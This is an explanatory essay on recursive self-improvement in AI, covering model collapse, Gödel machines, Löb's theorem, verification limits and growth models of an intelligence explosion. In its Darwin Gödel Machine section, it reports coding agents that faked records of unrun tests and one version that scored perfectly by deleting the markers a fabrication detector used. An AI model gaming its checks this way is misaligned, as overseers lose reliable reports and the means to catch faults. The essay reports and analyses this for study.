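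The paper also addresses a different question by testing whether 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, behave like Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so Zenil used a list of 177,591 simple rules for producing strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

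He compared each model with a basic method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. A predictor that averages many methods and gives this one a tenth of the weight always assigns the true sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the basic method does, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind. All 26 models fell further behind than that on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model was 4.5 bits behind. The median was 36.5 bits, which means the model gave the sequence about a hundred-billionth of the probability that the basic method did.

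Zenil followed six of the models to 256 digits. Three settled at a roughly constant distance behind the basic method, while the other three kept falling further behind. But the one-tenth weight was his own choice of benchmark, and presenting the digits differently changed some of his other measurements. The results are evidence against the claim that training a model to predict text automatically makes it an ideal reasoner. No test involved a model improving itself, so they have little bearing on whether a model trained this way could go on learning.

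### Model collapse

Exact imitation assumes that the successor is trained on an unlimited amount of its predecessor's output. A limited sample introduces chance errors. If one sentence in a thousand contains a certain phrase, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A successor trained only on that sample will never use the phrase, and neither will any model after it.

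Zenil calculates how fast variety is lost in a simple case. He measures variety by the chance that two outputs differ, and shows that copying the frequencies in a sample of N outputs multiplies the expected variety by (1 − 1/N). Suppose a model recommends tea and coffee equally often, and each successor copies the frequencies in 100 of its predecessor's recommendations. On average, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds, and eventually some model recommends the same drink every time.

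In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this process famous as "model collapse" with experiments published in Nature. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

But developers have no reason to throw away their real data after each generation. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried keeping it and adding each model's output to it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, the error after 20 generations was 20 times the first generation's if new data replaced the old. If the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times the first generation's, however many generations followed. Zenil accepts that this result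 does not conflict with the earlier experiment, since the two describe different ways of training. Accumulating data prevents collapse, but does not by itself make each generation better than the last.

Developers now routinely train models on synthetic data. Finzi and colleagues call it crucial for improving models once developers have used up the natural text. Developers mix it with real data, have models rewrite human documents more clearly, and discard generated examples that fail a check. Discarding the failures is another case of the selection Ashby described. Zenil notes that whoever or whatever chooses the examples contributes to the result, because the model learns to match the examples that were kept.

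### Where actual systems get their information

Zenil distinguishes a closed loop, in which a model's own output is both the training material and the standard of success, from an open loop, in which something else can show that the output is wrong. A system can write nearly all its own training data and still be in an open loop. In practice, AI systems have many external signals:

| Signal | Example | What it leaves open |
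|---|---|---|
| The rules of a game | AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself | Everything outside the game |
| A proof checker | Lean checked the proofs that Astra wrote | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| Running a program | A coding system runs tests and times the result | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
| Experiments on other models | Anthropic's agents received a score for each training method | Whether a good score means lasting good behaviour |
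| Measurements | A laboratory instrument reports whether a reaction worked | Whether the experiment asked the right question |
| People | Users and paid reviewers correct answers, and writers publish new text | Mistakes that people also make |

The word "closed" has two meanings here, and confusing them makes the information argument look stronger than it is. Lean and the rules of chess are short programs. A computer that contained a model and a copy of Lean, with no outside connection, would be an open loop by Zenil's definition, because Lean checks proofs independently of the model. But the whole computer would still be a closed program, and the Kolmogorov bound would apply to everything it produced. It could still keep proving new theorems, limited mainly by time and memory.

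Measurements and people can provide facts that no calculation would reveal. A computer with no outside input might design a promising drug from the chemical data it already had, but someone would still have to test the drug on patients to find out whether it works.

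## Can a system know that its successor is better?

It is easy to propose a change to a program, but the change may make the program worse, as nearly every typing error does. A system that improves itself therefore needs a way to test changes as well as propose them, just as Ashby's chess machine needed the results of its games. A few games are enough to compare two chess strategies, but a successor will face situations that nobody has listed and will choose successors of its own. The system can require a proof that the successor is better, or it can try the successor out and accept some risk of being wrong.

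### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, relies entirely on proof. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, sets out how it may rewrite any part of its own code:

1. The program starts with some ordinary method for solving problems, which need not be a good one.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment, together with a utility function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes.
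3. While the ordinary method works on problems, a proof searcher derives one theorem after another from the axioms.
4. The searcher is looking for a theorem that switching to a particular new program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Expected utility is the average score over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.
5. When it finds a proof, the machine switches. The new program may have a different proof searcher, or none.

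Suppose a machine solves 10 problems an hour and has 1,000 hours left to run. A rewrite of its code would take 10 hours to install and raise the rate to 12. The machine would solve 11,880 problems instead of 10,000, so it should switch. With only 50 hours left, it would solve 480 instead of 500 and should keep its old code.

Schmidhuber argues that every rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite. But this holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that any agent must assume how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will also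 miss every improvement that it cannot prove to be one.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its equal

A machine can approve some rewrites without trusting anyone's judgement. For example, it can prove that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one in fewer steps. Approving a successor that will make its own decisions is harder because, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, the parent must affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. If the successor acts on proofs, the parent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same rules of proof, the parent has to prove that its own proofs are always right.

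A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it in one line, where Σ is a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic and ⊢ means "proves":

If Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

A system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only if it can also prove X. The argument resembles Gödel's, and it begins by assuming that the system has proved this if-then statement.

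1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then X is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Together with L, this gives a proof of X.
3. By the assumption, if X is provable, then X is true.
4. So if L is provable, X is true. But that is exactly what L states, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it has now proved L.
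5. The system can check that proof too. So it can prove that L is provable, and X follows.

Now let X be "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot rule out even this one mistake, let alone all mistakes.

A parent machine can still approve a successor that uses weaker rules. Let system 0 be ordinary arithmetic. System 1 has the same rules plus an axiom that everything system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same axiom about system 1, and so on. A machine using system 10 can approve a successor that uses system 9, which can approve one that uses system 8. After ten generations, the machine uses system 0 and cannot approve any successor this way. The later machines may be faster and have more memory, but each accepts fewer proofs than its parent. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named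 this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

They also proposed ways around it. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, they constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, yet none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Another option is to limit which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's argument needs three assumptions about knowledge or belief: that an agent knows what follows from what it knows, that when it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and that it knows every theorem of its logic. Standard models of rational agents make these assumptions and become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences like L. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency, though any such logic has to give up part of what made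 the standard ones attractive.

The remaining option is to stop requiring proof. A professor cannot prove that her own reasoning is sound, but she can still recognize a student who is better than she is. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle if a machine requires a guarantee before it acts, but a much smaller one if it can act on good evidence.

### Rice's theorem and the checking of programs

A system might examine its successor's code instead of trusting the successor's proofs. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose we take any program that deletes no files and add a last line that deletes one. The new program deletes a file if and only if the original reaches its end, so a perfect detector of file deletion would solve the halting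 problem.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to self-modification. If a rule turns each program into its next version and makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it keeps its safety status when modified. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to that property.

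Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be certified as permanently safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a single method that works for every program. For example, a heating controller could revise its timetable every night for ever while a fixed last line of code kept the temperature below 25 degrees. An engineer can prove that the limit will hold, provided no revision can change that line.

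Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" clearly won't delete any files. Researchers in France have written CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. They were able to do this because they designed the compiler and its proof together. A self-improving system could similarly accept only changes that come with proofs.

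Moser and colleagues show that a test that requires proof never accepts a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones. They also consider ways to protect a test from the candidate that runs it and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Adding randomness to the test does not help. Hiding the test's code makes such a candidate harder to build, but such a program is still possible. They point out that their theorems do not cover a test that consults a person. But a human reviewer escapes the limit only by doing something that no program can, and is not guaranteed to be right either.

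Time limits help more. A test that runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed number of steps each can always find an improvement if there is one, as measured within those limits. The troublesome candidate then fails because it would have to run the whole test inside itself and would not finish in time.

However, a time limit creates a different problem. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs that gets steadily worse while its test scores rise. In their example, the first program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. The next solves one task quickly, gets one wrong and solves the other 18 slowly, so its score rises to 1 while the number it can solve without the limit falls to 19. After ten such updates, the score has risen to 10 and the number of solvable tasks has fallen to 10, though no program was trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend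 occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

### From proofs to tests

In 2025 researchers from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites that software, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives versions that still work and picks the next ones to modify from that archive. It favours high scorers but sometimes picks a weaker version, since a change that does not help now may make a later improvement possible.

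The score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model never changed, so the gains came from better tools and working methods.

Some agents also faked records of tests they had never run. When the researchers set the system to reduce such fabrication, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. A proof searcher with correct axioms could not have accepted that change, but a system that selects versions only by their scores will accept it.

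The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that a version better at programming will be better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe two successors that change how the system judges its versions. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term promise of a version's whole line of descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but in separate stages so that the target doesn't shift constantly. This could stop agents from exploiting a fixed test, but agents and evaluators might also drift together towards something useless.

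The most complete attempt that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes is A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks and four rounds on the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model without human intervention. It chose the data and training methods, launched the runs and selected what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where it came eighth out of roughly 4,000 and the best human entry scored 0.87. During the process, the system detected that candidates were setting records on its internal measure without improving on the external one, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. People had still set the objective and the range of options, and the trained model did not take over training the next one.

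### Twenty changes in a row

Tests leave a chance of error, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of changes. Suppose each accepted change has a 0.95 probability of being a real improvement, independently of the others. The probability that 20 accepted changes are all improvements is then 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.36.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, can repair a detected mistake. Suppose a later retest catches 80 percent of the bad changes, and the system removes them without losing any good ones. The probability that a change leaves an undetected mistake then falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

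| Checks after acceptance | No bad change left after 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| One retest that catches 80% of mistakes | 82% | 37% |
| Two independent retests like this | 96% | 82% |
| Any number of retests with the same blind spot as the original test | 36% | 0.6% |

The last row matters most in practice. Repeating the test can correct for bad luck, but a version that scores well by hiding its failures will score well every time. Rollback also becomes harder once later changes depend on a bad one. Mistakes may not be independent either, because a change that damages the system's own testing makes every later mistake more likely.

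Still, progress does not require all 20 changes to succeed. If 19 changes each raise performance by 2 percent and one lowers it by 1 percent, the final system is about 44 percent better than the original. The figure of 0.36 is much more worrying for safety, where one bad change may do serious harm.

### When better scores make learning worse

A change can raise a system's score and still damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can enlarge the set of rules it can consider. In the paper's example, the learner answers yes where a polynomial curve is above zero and no where it is below, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results.

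Suppose a learner has ten examples whose answers came from coin tosses. A polynomial curve of degree nine can match all ten, so every increase in degree that improves the fit looks like progress. But the learner will be right only half the time on new examples, because their answers are also random.

Wang and colleagues ask when a learner with enough data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. They prove that self-modification preserves this guarantee if and only if the capacity of all the rules the learner could ever reach, taken together, stays bounded. They measure capacity by the largest number of examples that a set of rules can match whatever the answers are. In their model, an agent changes itself only if it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. It can still lose the guarantee if its utility depends on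 how well it fits a small sample. Schmidhuber's machine considers its whole future, so it could avoid this loss, but only if its axioms allowed it to foresee the loss.

One proposal is to accept a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a limit that can rise with the amount of training data. Its guarantee assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is doubtful for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks can fit random answers to huge numbers of examples, yet when trained on real answers they often do well on new examples.

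### Must a system understand itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that self-improvement stalls for another reason. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation. They call this the "introspection threshold" and model it on von Neumann's threshold for machines that build other machines. They construct a program that runs a copy of its own code in a simulator for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code based on it. A theorem of Stephen Kleene shows that programs can have this kind of access to their own code.

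Zhang and colleagues examine whether current language models can form a model of their own processing, use it to predict their behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and change themselves in response. They find only "quasi-introspection", since the models can monitor themselves to some extent but lack full access to their own workings.

The proofs show that such programs are possible in theory, but the claim about a threshold in language models is still a conjecture. No one has a way to measure how close a model is to that threshold. The conjecture's proponents acknowledge that crossing it would not guarantee improvement, because the outcome also depends on how the system evaluates and modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without access to its language model's inner workings, though it relied on tests that people had written. A system that can run and test a separate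 copy of itself may have little need to simulate itself internally.

### Knowing which question to work on

Every test so far takes the goal as given. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, finds that improvement tends to be strongest where proof checkers or running programs judge the results, and weakest where a model relies on its own confidence. The survey presents this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. In one experiment it reports, the amount of new content fell by 55 percent when models criticized their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. They started making progress again after a single outside check in the third round.

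The survey divides the choice of research problems into two tasks. One is judging whether a proposed project is sound, and researchers can test how well models do this. A benchmark called SoundnessBench compares models' judgments of 1,099 proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with the reviewers' ratings. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic, and the benchmark's paper concludes that they were not yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

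The other task is deciding which questions deserve attention and noticing when one stops deserving it. A system could have a reliable test and still spend years getting better at something that no longer matters. A pharmaceutical laboratory, for example, might keep improving a drug, and succeed in every trial, after a vaccine had eliminated the disease. The survey suggests testing whether a system will abandon a line of work while its score is still rising, and checking whether later events justify the decision. It also proposes a benchmark of deliberately outdated goals, which researchers could build now but have not.

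## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

A system that can test its successors and identify which problems matter may still improve more slowly over time, because it finds the easy improvements first. But each improvement also makes it better at finding the next one. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which effect is larger.

### What different returns imply

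A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = c·Iᵖ

Here I is the system's capability, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p represents the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much further progress a given gain in capability yields. If p is 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable gains twice as much each year, so both grow by the same percentage. If p is 2, it gains four times as much.

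Suppose capability starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| p | Growth rate once capability reaches 4 | Capability after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 4 | 400 | Infinite |

When p is below 1, capability rises without limit but its percentage growth keeps falling. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity at time

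T = I₀¹⁻ᵖ / (c(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. In the last row of the table, this gives 1 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 20 years.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) extend this result to less regular processes. If capability always rises at least as fast as the equation requires for some p above 1, it becomes infinite by time T at the latest. If p is 1 or less and c has a fixed maximum, capability never becomes infinite. They also want companies to estimate p from their own records by checking how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises.

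The estimate depends on how one measures capability, though. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm, which changes p from 1 to 0 even though the machine is the same. Anbar Jafari and colleagues claim that their estimate holds under any rescaling of individual test results that preserves their order, but Walsh's example shows that it does not. The choice of scale matters less in the extreme case where capability becomes infinite at a certain date, because its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date.

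The growth rate matters as well as the exponent. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double, which is too slow to count as a wealth explosion. A system with p = 0.9 that starts by growing at 100 percent a year would be about a thousand times as capable after ten years. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could therefore happen even with diminishing returns.

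In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a system's rate of improvement as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) shows that if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is only linear.

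### Shrinking gains and shrinking intervals

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligence always brings proportionately more skill at designing intelligence. It describes growth over generations of machines, not years. Suppose people can design a machine 1.1 times as capable as themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine is also 1.1 times as good a designer, so it can design one 1.1 times as capable as itself. The 49th machine is then more than 100 times as capable as people. Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only until superintelligence arrives.

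If each generation takes the same time, this produces exponential growth. But both the gains and the intervals could change, and two simple series show how much that matters.

In the first series, the gains shrink, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. In Walsh's version, a system starts with a capability of 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the system never doubles its original capability. But the limit depends on the first gain. If that gain were ten times the original capability and each later gain were half the previous one, the system would approach 21 times its original capability, which could be far above any human.

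In the second series, the gains stay the same but the intervals halve, as in Yudkowsky's example of computing speed. Suppose each generation adds a tenth of the original capability and the first takes two years. The first n generations take 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, so infinitely many fit into four years, and their equal gains add up without limit. But a real process could follow at most the first part of this series, because the machines would eventually have to work impossibly fast. The twentieth generation would have to design, build and test its successor in about two minutes, and the thirtieth in about a tenth of a second.

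Diminishing gains can add up to an infinite total. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. But the series grows too slowly to give much support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Its total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so a system that made one such gain a month would need more than a thousand years to get there.

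The computer scientist Drew McDermott called Chalmers's argument for superintelligence unsound because a series of exponentially smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition in the argument, which counts a machine as the next in the series only if it exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ.

Suppose people score 100 and the first machine to surpass them scores 110, so that δ is 10. If the best machine it can build scores 115, the gain of 5 is too small to count, and the series stops. Chalmers is right that the argument is valid, but in McDermott's example the premise that each machine will build a significantly better one is false. A definition can't show that such machines will exist, and Chalmers acknowledges that the argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

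He also argues that even if machines came close to the limits of intelligence, they could still gain a great deal from speed and numbers. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far more capable than any human, whatever its intelligence.

### Doing a task and improving at it

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with an example. He thinks the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have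 been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example would still not help him much, because Turing's machines could not design other machines, and his advantage over them as a designer may have been very large.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parallel argument. If people could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, including training teachers, the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. Machines may not have the same limits, but the parallel shows that success at one step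 does not guarantee equal success at the next.

Walsh makes the related point that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He considers this one of the best arguments against a singularity. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. By 2016, people had made neural networks much better at recognizing speech and images, but the networks' better performance had done nothing to improve the methods for training them.

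Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much improvement remains to be found. Yampolskiy also thinks Walsh's point is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

AI systems have since begun to improve the methods for training AI systems. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well. AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The feedback that Walsh found missing in 2016 therefore exists, but in this case it was weak.

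### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that understanding a natural system becomes harder as one goes deeper, because each advance requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow progress towards understanding human thought.

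Allen's *The Singularity Isn't Near* disputes Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, it argues that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To get this software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require research to accelerate massively.

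Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He argued that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome that produces it. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. This is less than many computer programs contain. The brain looks far more complicated because it repeats the same patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that better methods had sped up about 43,000-fold between 1988 and 2003, while faster hardware had sped it up about 1,000-fold.

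The genome argument limits how much design information the brain needs, but not how hard it is to work out what that information does. Finzi and colleagues found with their rows of cells that a short rule can produce patterns that take a lot of computation to understand. The genome also produces a brain only inside a living cell and a growing body, which supply much of what makes the information usable. Kurzweil's software example is better evidence against a general brake, though it covers only one kind of problem over 15 years.

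Much of the progress in AI since 2011 has come from the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, with engineers training large networks without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may still slow brain science, but it slows AI only if AI depends on that science. AI research could have its own brake if each new model makes the next one harder to understand and improve.

### Civilisations and single minds

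François Chollet, the creator of a widely used neural network software library, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A person raised alone in the jungle does not become a scientist, however good his brain. People solve problems with language, books, computers and institutions that billions of others have built up over thousands of years. Chollet therefore thought that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that no single AI system could create one greater than itself, just as no single person could. He added that improving one part of a system turns other parts into bottlenecks, and that scientific progress has been roughly linear.

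Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He observed that people had also developed their knowledge of Go collectively over many generations, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after playing against itself for three days. Adding more people does not always help much, either. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, with advice from strong players. Human groups are inefficient because their members can exchange thoughts only through slow channels such as speech and writing.

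Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's argument would not prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket. People's brains are nearly the same size and design, so the small differences in what people achieve are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do.

This disproves the claim that one system can never outdo a civilisation, but it does not show that one could do so at AI research. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games under exact rules and learn at once who had won. A researcher testing a new training method may have to wait weeks for the result and then interpret it. Kasparov's victory also fits part of Chollet's account, since Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess.

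When the question is about a large number of machines, Chollet and Yudkowsky agree more than they seem to. If improving AI takes a civilisation, copies of an AI system might form one. They could divide the work and share everything they learned, without teaching each new copy from scratch. Chollet's point about bottlenecks would still apply. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, but who still had ordinary computers for their experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. He gave no measurements to support this guess, and nobody could have tested it at the time.

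They also disagreed about the historical record. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that real systems with this kind of feedback never do. But the number of workers, machines and researchers has grown too, so total output could grow exponentially even if each researcher achieved less than before.

### When exponential effort buys linear gains

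Thorstad thinks believers in a singularity have not justified their assumptions about growth. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take about 20 years, which is too slow for the explosions many writers describe. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims like these need unusually good evidence, and that a brief period of rapid growth is not enough, because the rapid growth would have to continue while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude.

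One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

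The chess and Go results look different when measured by the odds of winning instead of by rating. Ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so these results alone cannot show that intelligence grows slowly. Thorstad's argument is more persuasive for weather forecasting, where people care about how many days ahead a forecast is useful.

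*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) explains why forecasts improve so slowly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, even though the rules involve no chance. One of the paper's examples follows a number that changes every second. Each new value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. A sequence that starts at 0.5 goes to −1.65 and then jumps around between about −2 and 2.

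Suppose the number is an object's position in metres and someone measures the start with an error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. The forecast is useful for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to only 74 seconds. The error grows by an average factor of about 1.74 each second, so each million-fold improvement in accuracy adds only the 25 seconds it takes the error to grow a million-fold. Even with an error as small as the Planck length, the smallest measurable distance according to the paper, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the first one.

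Weather is chaotic in the same way. Some researchers think that detailed local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, a limit that would also apply to a superintelligence. Benthall argues more generally that a system can improve its predictions by making its calculations more accurate and faster, but only until they are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. After that, it needs better hardware or new data, which it can't get just by rewriting itself.

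Both arguments show that intelligence has limits, but neither shows that people are close to them. Engineers also don't have to predict a system they can control. Nobody knows exactly how the air will move around an aircraft over the next hour, but an autopilot keeps the aircraft level by measuring its orientation many times a second and correcting small errors. Similarly, a superintelligence might design a better flood barrier even if it couldn't forecast next month's weather.

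Small advantages can also add up. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games. Designing better AI systems is also very different from predicting the weather, because a designer can try many ideas and keep the ones that work without knowing in advance which will.

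### Measuring the returns to research

Thorstad's best evidence comes from measurements of research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. After adjusting for inflation, companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but for less than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the productivity of research on computer chips had fallen by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but only by devoting far more effort to it. Thorstad expects AIs that do research to face the same problem as human researchers because the cause lies in the subject they are studying.

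But falling productivity does not necessarily mean self-improvement would slow down. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors. If twice as many transistors could have done twice as much chip research, progress would have accelerated rapidly. In fact, people did most of the research, so doubling the number of transistors did not double the amount of research.

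Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in a 2025 study for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

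Each doubling in efficiency makes the next one require 2 to the power 1/r times as much effort, but it also supplies twice as many researchers. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the effort required, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, the exponent p in the growth equation is 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

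| r | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 1.8 | 43% shorter | 7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which means that it needs a thousandth of the computing power to do the same work, not that it is a thousand times as intelligent. Even so, the table shows why the dispute about whether r is above or below 1 can be misleading. An r of 0.8 rules out infinite growth, but it would still allow enormous progress within a few years if the first doubling were fast enough.

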